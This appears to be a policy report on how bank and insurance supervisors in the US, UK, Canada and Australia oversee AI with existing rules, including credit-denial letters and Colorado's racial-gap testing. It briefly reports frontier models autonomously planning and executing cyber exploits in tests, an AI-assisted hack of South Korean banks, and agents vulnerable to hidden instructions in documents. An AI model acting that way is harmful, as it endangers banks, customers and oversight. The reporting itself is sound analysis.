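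The OCC framework's legal status is weak by design. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that it sets no supervisory expectations for banks, that banks need not use it to assess themselves, and that examiners "may" use it. It could still carry weight in practice. Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it is not legally binding. Banks also have good reason to prepare answers to the questions they expect examiners to ask.

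The framework is mainly for generative and agentic AI, since the April guidance already covers other models. Its most useful addition is a better way to decide how much scrutiny a system needs. A bank may classify a use by its possible consequences, how much authority the system has and the degree of human oversight, and give less weight to how sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps employees draft internal documents. By this standard, our customer-service agent would get more scrutiny once it could waive fees than when it could only answer questions.

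Several of the sixteen components correspond to the problems that validators would have with that agent. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises them:

- Before launch, and after any material change, the bank may document what the agent can do, which systems it can reach and when a person must review or suspend it.
- The bank may adapt the scope and frequency of model risk work for systems that give varying answers or that a vendor updates continuously.
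- Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.
- Security staff may treat the agent's permissions and tools as part of what an attacker could exploit.
- Plans for stopping and recovering from failures may cover outside agents that contact the bank, such as one a customer uses to manage their money.

The framework also distinguishes between a person who approves each action before it happens and one who watches the system and can intervene. Watching is probably enough for a five-dollar refund, but most customers would want a person to approve closing an account.

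The word "may" appears throughout. If an examiner learns that a bank has never tested its agent against hidden instructions in documents, the examiner can raise this as a sign of weak security but cannot cite the framework as a rule the bank has broken.

The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A good argument for this is that an agent's mistakes turn up as ordinary problems, such as a wrong payment or a breach of consumer law, and banks already have people responsible for those. The drawback is that a bank may never add up these risks. If ten departments rent the same language model, one faulty update can affect them all on the same day, even though each department recorded only a modest risk. Banks following the guidance on ordinary models consider this kind of shared dependence. The new framework does not require banks to aggregate their AI risk, although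 Morrison Foerster's summary lists concentrations among the things that internal reports may include.

In April, OCC Bulletin 2026-13 said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future", covering generative and agentic AI in particular. The November framework is not that request, and it is unclear whether the agencies have issued one. Newsroom America does not mention one in its report on the framework, and says only that the OCC intends to update the framework regularly in response to feedback.

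### The state examiners' playbook

The OCC supervises national banks and federal savings associations, but state agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Pape reported on 16 September 2026 that the agencies' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, had just published the playbook, a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers. It is also optional for examiners, so it helps them inspect banks without imposing new duties on the banks.

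The state regulators' AI exam playbook covers generative AI, which the federal guidance on models leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). The playbook probably matters most for small institutions. A community bank with $2 billion in assets is well below the federal threshold of $30 billion, so even its credit-scoring model may get little attention under the federal guidance. State agencies also supervise many nonbank lenders that have no federal bank examiner.

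PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026) predicts that state examiners will ask banks and other financial companies at their next examination where they are using AI. A small bank may find this hard to answer, because its software suppliers can add a language model to a product it has used for years. If the bank doesn't know about the addition, it can't control it. In asking the question, examiners return to the inventory, the part of the 2011 process that is easiest to apply to an AI agent.

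### Canada's alternative

Canada's federal financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, widened its model guidance to include the newest systems. It published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. The guideline's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning methods, and it refers to a model's "results" where the American text refers to quantitative estimates. The language model behind a customer-service agent would therefore very likely count as a model, even though its output is text.

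The guideline applies to federally regulated insurers and trust companies as well as banks. It has no equivalent of the $30 billion threshold and relies on proportionality instead, so a small lender with simple models can do less. An institution keeps an inventory of its models, rates each one's risk and governs it from proposal to retirement. The rating can reflect how autonomous a model is and how it affects customers, which is close to the OCC's approach to agents. But Canada's regulator expects institutions to take these steps, while the OCC offers them as ideas for an examiner.

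Including agents in the guideline does not solve the technical problems. Like an American bank, a Canadian bank will have no later event to check its agent's advice against, and its vendor can be just as secretive. But it will have to name someone responsible for the agent, arrange an independent review, and decide in advance how to monitor it. The American agencies could fairly reply that banks wasted effort when examiners applied an old framework rigidly to new systems, and that the same could happen in Canada. Until the guideline has been in force for a year or two, nobody can say which approach catches more failures.

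### Do examiners already have the tools?

Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have tools they can use to make sure AI systems operate safely, even though recent federal guidance stopped short of rules for AI.

This view has considerable merit. An examiner can already ask a bank for its list of AI systems, the vendor's contract, the record of an agent's actions and the names of the people who approved it, and can ask whether any reviewer has ever forced a change. This requires no new statute or regulator. General tools also stay useful longer than detailed rules. A rule written for chatbots in 2023 would probably have been of little use in overseeing an agent that moves money.

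A critic of the April guidance, writing in American Banker, accepts that the old framework did not fit language models but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. The critic also warns that governance can exist only on paper, noting that Enron had a risk committee. As evidence that many firms are unprepared, the critic cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21 per cent had mature arrangements for governing them. Those figures are for companies in general, and banks may well do better because they have long experience managing models.

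The OCC's later framework answers part of the objection, but it doesn't provide a standard for judging the evidence that examiners collect. Suppose two banks each test a customer-service agent on 1,000 conversations and find no serious errors. One bank's examiner is satisfied, while the other's wants 100,000 conversations and a team hired to attack the agent. If the banks were testing a credit score, the examiners could settle much of the disagreement by checking how many borrowers defaulted. With the agent, each examiner would be relying on personal judgement, and the bank with the more lenient one would have no reason to test further.

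## What financial supervisors have found where existing rules are the AI rules

Britain, Australia and the US federal government have no general AI statute covering banks, so supervisors there apply their existing rules. Several have published findings from their examinations of how firms use AI. These findings are the closest available evidence of how older rules perform without AI-specific law, although supervisors keep most of the detail confidential.

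### Britain and "wait and see"

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees whether banks and insurers are financially sound. Both hold that their existing rules cover AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA points in particular to the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable. If a British bank's AI customer-service agent wrongly told people they owed a late fee, the FCA would not need a rule that mentions AI to ask how the bank had tested the agent and which executive was responsible for it.

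In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (20 January 2026), the Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, accused the authorities of taking a risky "wait and see" approach. The committee wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to run stress tests designed for AI. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. Regulators can oversee a designated supplier directly, instead of relying on each bank to manage it.

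*Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (Wiles, 2026) reports that the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA all rejected the label. The fullest reply, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), came from a deputy governor of the Bank. It lists a 2022 discussion paper on how the rules apply to AI, a 2023 set of model risk principles for banks, a survey of AI use every two years and a series of meetings with firms in late 2025. At two of these meetings, the PRA went through topics such as model tiering, independent validation and monitoring with chief risk officers from some of the largest firms.

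The Bank has done more than wait, but most of the actions on Breeden's list involve gathering information or sharing advice, while the committee was asking for tests and designations. The 2023 principles come closest to a standard that an examiner could hold a firm to, but the PRA wrote them for banks, not insurers. Breeden also notes that the industry welcomed the PRA's approach, which is weak evidence that it protects customers, because firms would bear the cost of anything stricter.

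The Bank agreed with the committee in principle on stress tests but did not promise a dedicated AI exercise. It is analysing economic scenarios, adding AI to its cyber and operational tests, and working on simulations of whether AI trading agents might all sell at once.

The Bank's assessment of the risk changed quickly. In April 2026 Breeden wrote that financial firms did not appear to have adopted generative or agentic AI in ways that would threaten the whole system, though the risk could grow rapidly. In May the Bank joined the FCA and the Treasury in a statement of practical steps for firms to take under the existing rules on operational resilience, sooner than a legislature could have passed a statute. By July the Bank's governor, Bailey (2026), was warning in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* that the most advanced models had planned and carried out cyber exploits on their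 own in test environments, and the Bank was considering whether firms' current standard of recovery from an attack was still adequate.

The Treasury made its first designations in July. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, with oversight starting on 13 July. The Treasury acted before the committee's deadline, but about twenty months after regulators published the final rules for such suppliers. Google and Microsoft sell AI as well as computing, but the list includes no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. If many banks' agents depended on one such developer's model, regulators would still have to work mainly through the banks.

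Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the FCA, identified a related weakness when its board asked him to study how AI could change retail finance. The FCA published his review, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, on 6 July 2026. According to CMS's *The Mills Review*, a law firm's summary, Mills considers the existing framework broadly sound but expects it to come under strain as AI systems gain autonomy. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026), from another law firm, reports his conclusion that supervision cannot remain firm-by-firm when firms share the same AI suppliers. An examiner who visits one bank at a time may find each well prepared for a supplier's failure and miss that they all plan to switch to the same alternative.

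The FCA became more specific on 19 October, when it published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from supervisory work. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) describes the guidance as help in applying the existing framework. The guidance also warns about "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026). In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

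The FCA explained in 2024 that its rules applied to AI, but firms had to wait until late 2026 for these examples of what the rules meant in practice. Many of them were presumably building systems in the meantime.

### What American auditors found

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed seven financial regulators and read their guidance and examination documents. Officials at most of the agencies said their existing powers were generally sufficient. They examine AI when their ordinary planning identifies it as a risk, usually as part of a broader examination.

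According to the report, the OCC had issued 17 "matters requiring attention" about AI since the 2020 fiscal year. These are written demands that a bank correct a deficient practice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had brought six AI-related enforcement actions since 2020. The SEC had brought at least eight in 2023 and 2024, some of them against parties that had lied about using AI.

GAO also describes an OCC review of AI at seven large banks between 2019 and 2023. Many of the banks managed their models satisfactorily, and the review led to no matters requiring attention. But some had rated their AI models as low risk without explicitly considering how they differed from simpler ones. Banks validate low-risk models less often and less thoroughly, so they are less likely to discover that such a rating is wrong. The banks gave reasons for their ratings, and the OCC recommended that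 they also consider legal, operational and reputational risks.

All seven banks gave the OCC only limited information about how they checked their AI for bias. These were large banks, and the OCC had asked specifically about AI, so a routine examination of a smaller bank would probably have produced even less. The OCC said it planned to keep assessing the subject.

GAO judged that the bank regulators' 2011 guidance on models generally agreed with the leading practices in the federal government's voluntary AI framework. That finding does not cover the guidance that replaced it in 2026.

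### The gap at credit unions

GAO's most serious finding concerned credit unions, lenders owned by their members. Their federal supervisor, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), had guidance on only one type of model, used to estimate how changes in interest rates would affect a credit union's finances. NCUA had last updated that guidance in October 2016, and it contained little that would help a credit union validate an AI system it had bought to approve loans.

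The NCUA also cannot examine the company that sold the system. Bank regulators can inspect a service that a supplier performs for a bank as if the bank were performing it. The NCUA had a similar power, which expired at the end of 2001. In 2003, 2015 and 2025, GAO suggested that Congress consider restoring it. Credit unions need this oversight more than large banks do, because they typically cannot afford to build AI themselves.

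GAO recommended that the NCUA make its model guidance broader and more detailed. The agency generally agreed, but two months later its board heard that the agency had concluded that guidance for specific uses of AI would be more effective, and that any new requirements would go through formal rulemaking (CU Times, 2025). This approach has some merit, since a loan model and a chatbot need different tests. In March 2026 the agency told GAO that it had launched a web page of AI resources. GAO replied that the page did not replace detailed guidance, and it still lists the recommendation as open.

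The NCUA's chairman also warned GAO that giving the agency power over suppliers could leave credit unions with fewer and worse services. A small supplier might stop serving credit unions to avoid federal inspections. But the same suppliers often sell to banks, whose regulators can already inspect those suppliers.

This gap matters for laws that rely on existing supervision. Colorado's 2024 clause for banks also covered credit unions, although bank and credit union supervisors had very different tools. The NCUA's guidance would surely have failed the clause's equivalence condition. A clause that required only federal supervision would have treated a credit union's untested loan model as adequately overseen.

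### Closer questioning, and a dispute over criticism

American examiners asked banks more about AI in 2026. *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a June Reuters report carried by The Daily Record, relies on three unnamed people familiar with the examinations. They said the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to map their AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. Examiners also asked about suppliers' subcontractors, limits on the data a system could reach, and "kill switches" for shutting it down, including who had authority to use them.

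Examiners had to ask for a map, which suggests that banks' existing model inventories did not provide one, perhaps because many AI tools fell outside the banks' definition of a model. The agencies were still gathering information and had not restricted particular uses. In a speech in May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said "we should assess whether our supervisory guidance is fit for the future".

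By October, three American regulators were also asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed models, whether they used AI agents in their cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) adds that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

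Examiners must be able to act when they get a poor answer. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks and to escalate that criticism. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senator warned the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks.

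Banks have reasons to want a high bar for criticism by examiners. Representatives of three private organisations told GAO that examiners with little experience of AI might burden firms with unwarranted examinations or criticism. An examiner who does not understand an AI agent may well demand extensive documentation, and preparing it could take staff away from testing.

Requiring examiners to show that harm is likely or already under way would matter little for some failures. A credit model that becomes less accurate produces losses gradually, and the examiner can point to them. But an agent that nobody has tested against hidden instructions may produce no losses until an attacker finds the weakness, and the first loss could be large. Examiners would often have to wait for the attack before they could meet the requirement. The OCC has traditionally used matters requiring attention for practices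 with the potential to harm a bank, which allows examiners to raise this kind of weakness earlier.

In September a group of state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system (Pape, 2026). They want federal policy to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

### Australia's review

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority has published the most detailed recent findings. In late 2025 it reviewed AI at selected large banks, insurers and pension trustees, and in April 2026 it wrote to every firm it supervises. The letter, APRA (2026), does not name the firms it reviewed or give their number.

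All of the firms were using AI, and many were trialling or introducing it for loan applications, insurance claims and fraud detection. Most recognised that existing prudential standards applied to it, but few had put governance into practice. This matters for the debate in Britain because a regulator can be right that its rules cover AI, and firms can agree, without the rules having much effect on how firms run their systems.

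Monitoring was particularly weak. Firms relied on checking samples at fixed points, and few had continuous validation or monitoring to detect drift, bias or failing controls promptly. If a firm checks its claims model every January, a model that starts wrongly rejecting claims in February could go on doing so unnoticed until the following year.

Firms also had trouble assessing AI they had bought. Suppliers often embed models in other software, so the customer may not know which model it is using or what data the developer trained it on. Some firms depended heavily on one provider for several uses, and few had tested a plan for replacing a critical provider. APRA found limited evidence of contract terms on audit rights, model changes or incident notification.

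Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to examine AI, especially agents. Many boards were still acquiring the technical knowledge to question management effectively, and APRA thought they relied too heavily on suppliers' presentations. That reliance falls short of the "effective challenge" in the 2011 American guidance, because the supplier may know more about the AI than the board members do.

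APRA now expects each firm to keep an inventory of its AI tools and uses, though it does not say how many lacked one. It also criticises a tendency to treat AI as "just another technology". The OCC told its examiners in November not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Despite the apparent conflict, both could be right if a firm assigns AI problems to its ordinary risk teams and gives those teams new methods. APRA's findings suggest that firms find it easier to assign the problems than to provide the new methods.

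GAO describes one more review, in which the SEC examined the AI disclosures and governance of about 30 investment advisers in 2023.

| Review | Firms | What was missing | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC, 2019–2023 | Seven large banks | Risk ratings that reflected AI's complexity, at some banks; full information on bias, at all seven | Recommendations, but no matters requiring attention |
| SEC, 2023 | About 30 investment advisers | Comprehensive AI policies, at most; truthful claims about AI, at several | Part of the aim was to select advisers for closer examination |
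| APRA, late 2025 | Selected large banks, insurers and pension trustees | Continuous monitoring and tested exit plans, at most; audit skills, at many | A letter to all supervised firms, with a threat of enforcement |

The European Central Bank similarly found that few firms had adapted their data management to AI. But the reviews are hard to compare, because each supervisor chose its own firms and questions. APRA and the OCC chose large firms, which can afford more specialists. Smaller firms probably have weaker controls, though they may also use less AI.

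The published accounts of these reviews describe firms' policies, controls and governance. None reports that the supervisor ran a firm's model on test cases to see how often it was wrong. By reviewing policies and controls, an examiner can discover that a bank does not monitor its loan model for drift, but not whether the model has drifted.

### Who discovers AI incidents

There are few documented AI failures at supervised financial firms. Apart from discrimination in lending, the public cases include an automated fraud system, a loan programme and a cyberattack.

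In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau acted against a large bank whose automated fraud detection had unlawfully frozen customers' accounts. GAO does not say who noticed the problem first, but customers who could not reach their money must have noticed quickly. General consumer law was enough to deal with the failure, while Colorado's 2026 AI act might not cover it because the act exempts fraud prevention technology.

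A credit union used an AI-driven programme that approved loans instantly, without traditional steps such as verifying income. The NCUA sent the credit union a formal letter about insufficient governance, reporting and risk mitigation. The supervisor appears to have intervened over weak controls without waiting for a lawsuit. Financial supervisors are well placed to catch this kind of failure, because unverified incomes lead to bad loans whether or not AI is involved.

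The third case became public through an outsider, the security company CrowdStrike. Anand and colleagues report that in October 2026 CrowdStrike said a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. A perfect inventory of the banks' own models would not have helped, because the attacker was the one using the AI. The banks or their supervisor may have known about the attack earlier without disclosing it.

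No public account of these cases credits the firm's own monitoring. This doesn't show that firms' monitoring never works, because public cases overrepresent failures that a firm missed or handled badly. A bank that notices its chatbot quoting the wrong interest rate will normally correct it and, if necessary, repay customers, but it has little reason to announce the mistake.

### Reading a confidential record

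The main obstacle to learning what supervisors have found is confidentiality. Bailey wrote to the committee that the Bank could not publicly disclose what it had learned through supervision about individual firms' preparedness and use of AI tools, so his letter gives only an overall assessment. American examination findings are also normally confidential, and GAO published the number of the OCC's criticisms without naming the banks or describing the faults.

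Banks tell examiners more when they expect it to stay secret. Publishing a security weakness would also help attackers, and a rumour about a bank's controls can frighten depositors. But secrecy leaves outsiders with counts that are almost impossible to interpret.

The OCC's 17 matters requiring attention amount to roughly three a year. GAO's report does not give the number of AI systems examined, so serious problems could be common or rare. If examiners looked closely at 100 systems over the whole period, about one in six had a problem serious enough for formal criticism. If they looked at 2,000, fewer than one in 100 did. A low count could also mean that examiners failed to recognise problems.

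In the seven-bank review, the OCC found questionable risk ratings and limited information on bias but recorded no formal criticism. A bank with no AI-related matters requiring attention may therefore still have weaknesses that its examiner knows about. If regulators keep the higher threshold for criticism, the number of such matters may fall further even if banks' AI does not improve.

Published reviews such as APRA's are more informative because they report weaknesses whether or not these led to action. They support the conclusion that poor monitoring and opaque suppliers were common among the large firms reviewed, but they can't be used to estimate how many customers those weaknesses harmed.

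### Are the older rules working, or arriving late?

Supporters of existing rules can point out that supervisors found all of these weaknesses without an AI statute. The supervisors had access to the firms, the authority to question them and, in APRA's case, a credible threat of enforcement. They could also change their questions within months as the technology changed. AI statutes in Colorado and the EU, by contrast, have been delayed.

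Critics can reply that supervisors mostly found the weaknesses after firms had started using the systems. APRA discovered inadequate monitoring when firms were already introducing AI into loan processing and claims. American examiners were asking banks to map their AI in 2026, fifteen years after federal guidance told them to keep an inventory of models. A supervisor applying general principles also usually has to persuade a firm that its controls are inadequate, whereas a specific duty to keep an AI inventory would let an examiner cite a clear breach.

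The evidence favors the critics on timing but the supporters on access, because no new AI authority could have examined these firms as easily. Some of the delay has little to do with AI law. Supervisors could have used their existing powers to ask for inventories and continuous monitoring earlier, and APRA now asks for both without a new statute.

Gaps in supervisors' own powers are harder to fix, because supervisors cannot close them by asking better questions. The British regulators needed the Treasury to designate cloud suppliers before they could oversee them directly. The NCUA's authority over suppliers expired in 2001, and Congress had not restored it by February 2025.

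## Credit notices and insurance testing as substitutes for AI disclosure duties

Examiners' findings about a bank's lending model mostly stay confidential, but an applicant who is refused a loan gets a letter. Colorado's 2026 act accepts that letter as the state's AI notice if it contains enough information. The act also treats insurers as compliant because a separate state law governs their models. How much customers lose under either arrangement depends on what the letter must include and what the insurance law requires.

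### What the letter has to say

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act through Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A refusal must be in writing, name the federal agency that supervises the lender, and give the principal reasons. The lender can leave out the reasons if it tells the applicant they have 60 days to ask for them.

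The reasons must be specific, so it is not enough for a lender to write that the applicant scored too low or fell short of its internal standards. The lender has to name factors that its system scored, even puzzling ones such as the age of the applicant's car. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB thinks listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

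The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds further requirements if information from a credit bureau contributed to the refusal. Section 1681m of the U.S. Code requires the lender to name the bureau, disclose any credit score the lender used, and explain that the bureau did not make the decision. The applicant can get a free copy of the bureau's report and dispute mistakes in it. The lender must also list the main factors that lowered the bureau's score. Those factors do not count as reasons for the lender's own decision, so one letter may contain two similar lists, one explaining the score and the other explaining the refusal.

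Suppose a Colorado bank's machine-learning model refuses someone a personal loan. The bank could adapt the CFPB's *Regulation B Sample Form C-3* (2022) and send something like this:

> Dear Ms Ortiz,
>
> We cannot approve your application for a $12,000 loan. A credit-scoring system assessed it, and your result was below our minimum. The main reasons were:
>
> - debt compared with income
> - time in current job
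> - recent applications for credit
>
> We used a report from [credit bureau, address, telephone number]. The bureau did not make this decision and cannot explain it. You can get a free copy of the report if you ask within 60 days, and you can dispute anything in it that is wrong or incomplete.
>
> The bureau's score for you on 11 January was 641, on a scale from 300 to 850. High card balances and recent applications for credit lowered it most.
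>
> [Notice of the federal ban on credit discrimination, with the agency that enforces it against this bank]
>
> [Bank's name, address and telephone number]

The official form also includes a sentence telling applicants that the scoring system gives each item of information a numerical value. That is true of a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for income, debts and so on. But a machine-learning model may not assign separate values to individual items, so a bank that uses one could misdescribe its system by copying the sentence.

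### The same letter under Colorado's act

The Colorado General Assembly asks for several things that this letter lacks.

| Colorado's act asks for | The letter has | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The decision, in plain language | The refusal | Nothing |
| The system's role | A mention of a scoring system | Probably how far its result settled the matter |
| How to learn the system's name, version and developer | Nothing | All of it |
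| How to learn the kinds and sources of personal data used | The bureau's name and a few factors | Any other data the model used |
| How to correct wrong data | The right to dispute the bureau's report | Data from the bank's own files or other suppliers |
| How to get a human review | Nothing | All of it |

One more paragraph would fill most of these gaps:

> Our scoring model's result decided your application, and no employee reviewed it. You can call [number] to learn the model's name, version and developer, what kinds of personal data it used, and where the data came from. You can ask us to correct any of that data. You can also ask for a review by a trained employee who has the power to change the decision.

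This takes the bank little work until people call the number, which weakens the argument that state notices are an unmanageable second burden. The bank must also give notice before it uses the model. A prominent notice on its application page is enough, but a letter sent after a refusal comes too late.

The federal letter is better in one respect, because it gives the principal reasons for the decision, which Colorado's act does not expressly require. A letter that met only Colorado's requirements could name the company that built the model without mentioning that Ms Ortiz's debts were the problem.

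If the bank recorded her income as $32,000 instead of $52,000, she has a right to have the figure corrected, but the act does not require the bank to correct a score or a prediction. To get a new decision, she has to rely on her right to human review and reconsideration, which applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, written by lawyers for lenders, calls human review of credit decisions unworkable and counterproductive for fair lending. Review could harm fair lending because an employee who can overrule a model can also favour applicants they like, so the bank has to check both the employee and the model for bias. Federal law does not require a notice when an applicant accepts a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan, and the same lawyers ask whether the act does. The attorney general's rules may settle that question.

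### How accurate reasons can mislead

Even the reasons, the strongest part of the federal letter, depend on how the lender chooses them. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary, allows more than one method. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for everyone who applied. Suppose an applicant's score for debt is 10 points below the average for those who just passed, and their score for length of credit history is 2 points below. Against the average for all applicants, the same scores are 12 and 20 points below. The first method puts debt at the top of the letter and the second puts credit history there, and both letters are lawful.

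The disagreement gets worse when a model's factors interact. A bank might refuse anyone whose estimated probability of default is above 10 per cent. Its model gives a typical applicant 2 per cent. High debt or a short time in the job raises that to 3 per cent on its own, but the two together raise it to 14 per cent. Several recent credit applications always add 5 percentage points, so an applicant with all three problems gets 19 per cent.

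The bank could measure each factor's importance in at least three ways. It could add the factor to a typical applicant, remove it from this applicant, or calculate its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the factor's effect over every possible order of adding the factors.

| Factor | Added to a typical applicant | Removed from this applicant | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
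| High debt | +1 | −11 | 6 |
| Short time in job | +1 | −11 | 6 |
| Recent credit applications | +5 | −5 | 5 |

Recent applications are the main reason for the refusal by the first measure, but the least important by the other two. If the letter lists them first, the applicant may wait a year for them to age, reapply, and be refused again with an estimate of 14 per cent. Paying off the debt would have lowered the estimate to 8 per cent and got them the loan.

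The three calculations measure different things, so none of them is wrong. The commentary allows any method whose results are substantially similar to those of its two examples. Both examples compare points per factor, but this model has no such points, so the lender has to decide what the equivalent would be. Real models can have hundreds of inputs, many of them correlated, which gives the lender even more choice.

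In September 2023 the CFPB released a circular saying that when a complex model relied on a reason missing from the sample forms, lenders may not substitute the nearest sample reason if it is inaccurate or too general. *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025), from the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, lists the circular among the guidance the agency withdrew in May 2025. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, from America's Credit Unions, reports that the agency described the withdrawals as not necessarily final. The regulation that the circular explained still requires specific and accurate reasons.

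### Colorado's insurance law

Unlike a credit notice, Section 10-3-1104.9 makes the insurer accountable to the state for its models' results and gives the customer almost no written information.

The law covers marketing, underwriting, pricing and claims, among other practices. It bans unfair discrimination by race, ethnic origin, religion, sex, disability and several other characteristics, including through outside consumer data, such as credit or purchasing records, and models that use such data. Even if the insurer did not intend to discriminate, a model can be unlawful if the outside data correlate with race, the outcome is disproportionately bad for one group, and the difference is larger than the insurance risk reasonably explains. The list does not include age, so the law would not have helped the customers over sixty in the earlier example.

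The insurance commissioner's Regulation 10-1-1 turns the ban into duties for particular types of insurer. It applied to life insurers from November 2023, and since October 2025 it has also covered private car insurers and health benefit plans. An insurer that uses outside data, or models based on them, must:

- make its board or a board committee responsible for overseeing them
- keep an inventory of the data and models, with a record of versions
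- document how it tests for unfair discrimination and monitors performance, including drift
- set rules for choosing and overseeing suppliers
- have a process for complaints that gives customers enough information to act on an adverse decision
- report to the commissioner on its compliance.

A home insurer is subject to the statute's ban but has none of these governance duties yet. Colorado's AI act still treats it as compliant because the act refers to the statute, not the regulation. The insurer's customers therefore get only the ban in place of the AI act's notice and review.

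### Testing for racial gaps

Regulation 10-1-1 requires insurers to test but does not prescribe a calculation. The state's Division of Insurance published a draft method for life insurance in September 2023 but had still not adopted the method two years later, when it extended the governance rules. Few regulators have proposed anything as exact as this draft.

Life insurers generally do not ask about race, so the draft has them infer it from names and addresses with a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding:

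Probability of a group, given the names and address ∝ (share of people with that surname who belong to the group) × (share of the group with that first name) × (share of the group living in that neighbourhood)

In a simplified example with only two groups, 60 per cent of people with an applicant's surname are White and 40 per cent are Black. The applicant's first name belongs to 2 in 1,000 White people and 1 in 1,000 Black people. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's White people and 5 in 10,000 of its Black people. Multiplying these figures gives relative weights of 0.6 × 2 × 1 = 1.2 for White and 0.4 × 1 × 5 = 2 for Black, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 2 ÷ 3.2, or about 63 per cent.

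The insurer then compares approval rates. Suppose it approves 900 of 1,000 applicants whom it infers to be White and 336 of 400 whom it infers to be Black. The rates are 90 and 84 per cent, a gap of six percentage points, which chance alone would rarely produce in samples of this size. Under the draft, the insurer must find out which outside data contribute to a statistically significant gap of five points or more. It may first adjust for age, sex, tobacco use and the type and size of policy. If differences in smoking accounted for two of the six points, the insurer would pass. The draft has a similar test for premiums.

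Errors in the inference can hide a real gap. If the true approval rates are 90 and 84 per cent, but one person in five in each inferred group belongs to the other, the insurer will measure 88.8 and 85.2 per cent, a gap of only 3.6 points, and pass. Errors can also exaggerate a gap. A model that gives lower scores to a mostly Black neighbourhood will refuse its White residents more often too, and the method will count many of them as Black.

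A five-point threshold is also lenient for large insurers. If an insurer has 100,000 Black applicants, a gap of 4.9 points means 4,900 fewer approvals, but the draft would require no further investigation.

Still, this is the kind of evidence that credit notices never produce, since Ms Ortiz's letter covers only her own case.

The insurance rule mainly covers bias, drift and poorly supervised suppliers. The draft calculation measures only racial and ethnic gaps, so it would not detect a model that is equally inaccurate for everyone. Suppose an insurer's claims chatbot wrongly tells drivers that their policies cover hail damage. If it misleads all groups equally, the calculation would find no gap, and if it uses no outside consumer data, the regulation does not cover it. An older ban on misrepresenting insurance cover may help the drivers afterwards.

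Colorado's AI act would probably not have covered the chatbot either. The act excludes systems that only give customers information, as long as nobody markets or intends them for important decisions and a usage policy forbids that use. In this case, the insurers' special treatment takes no protection away from their customers. But if the chatbot began rejecting claims itself, those customers would lack the right to an explanation and a review that customers of any other kind of business would have.

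### A student lender in Massachusetts

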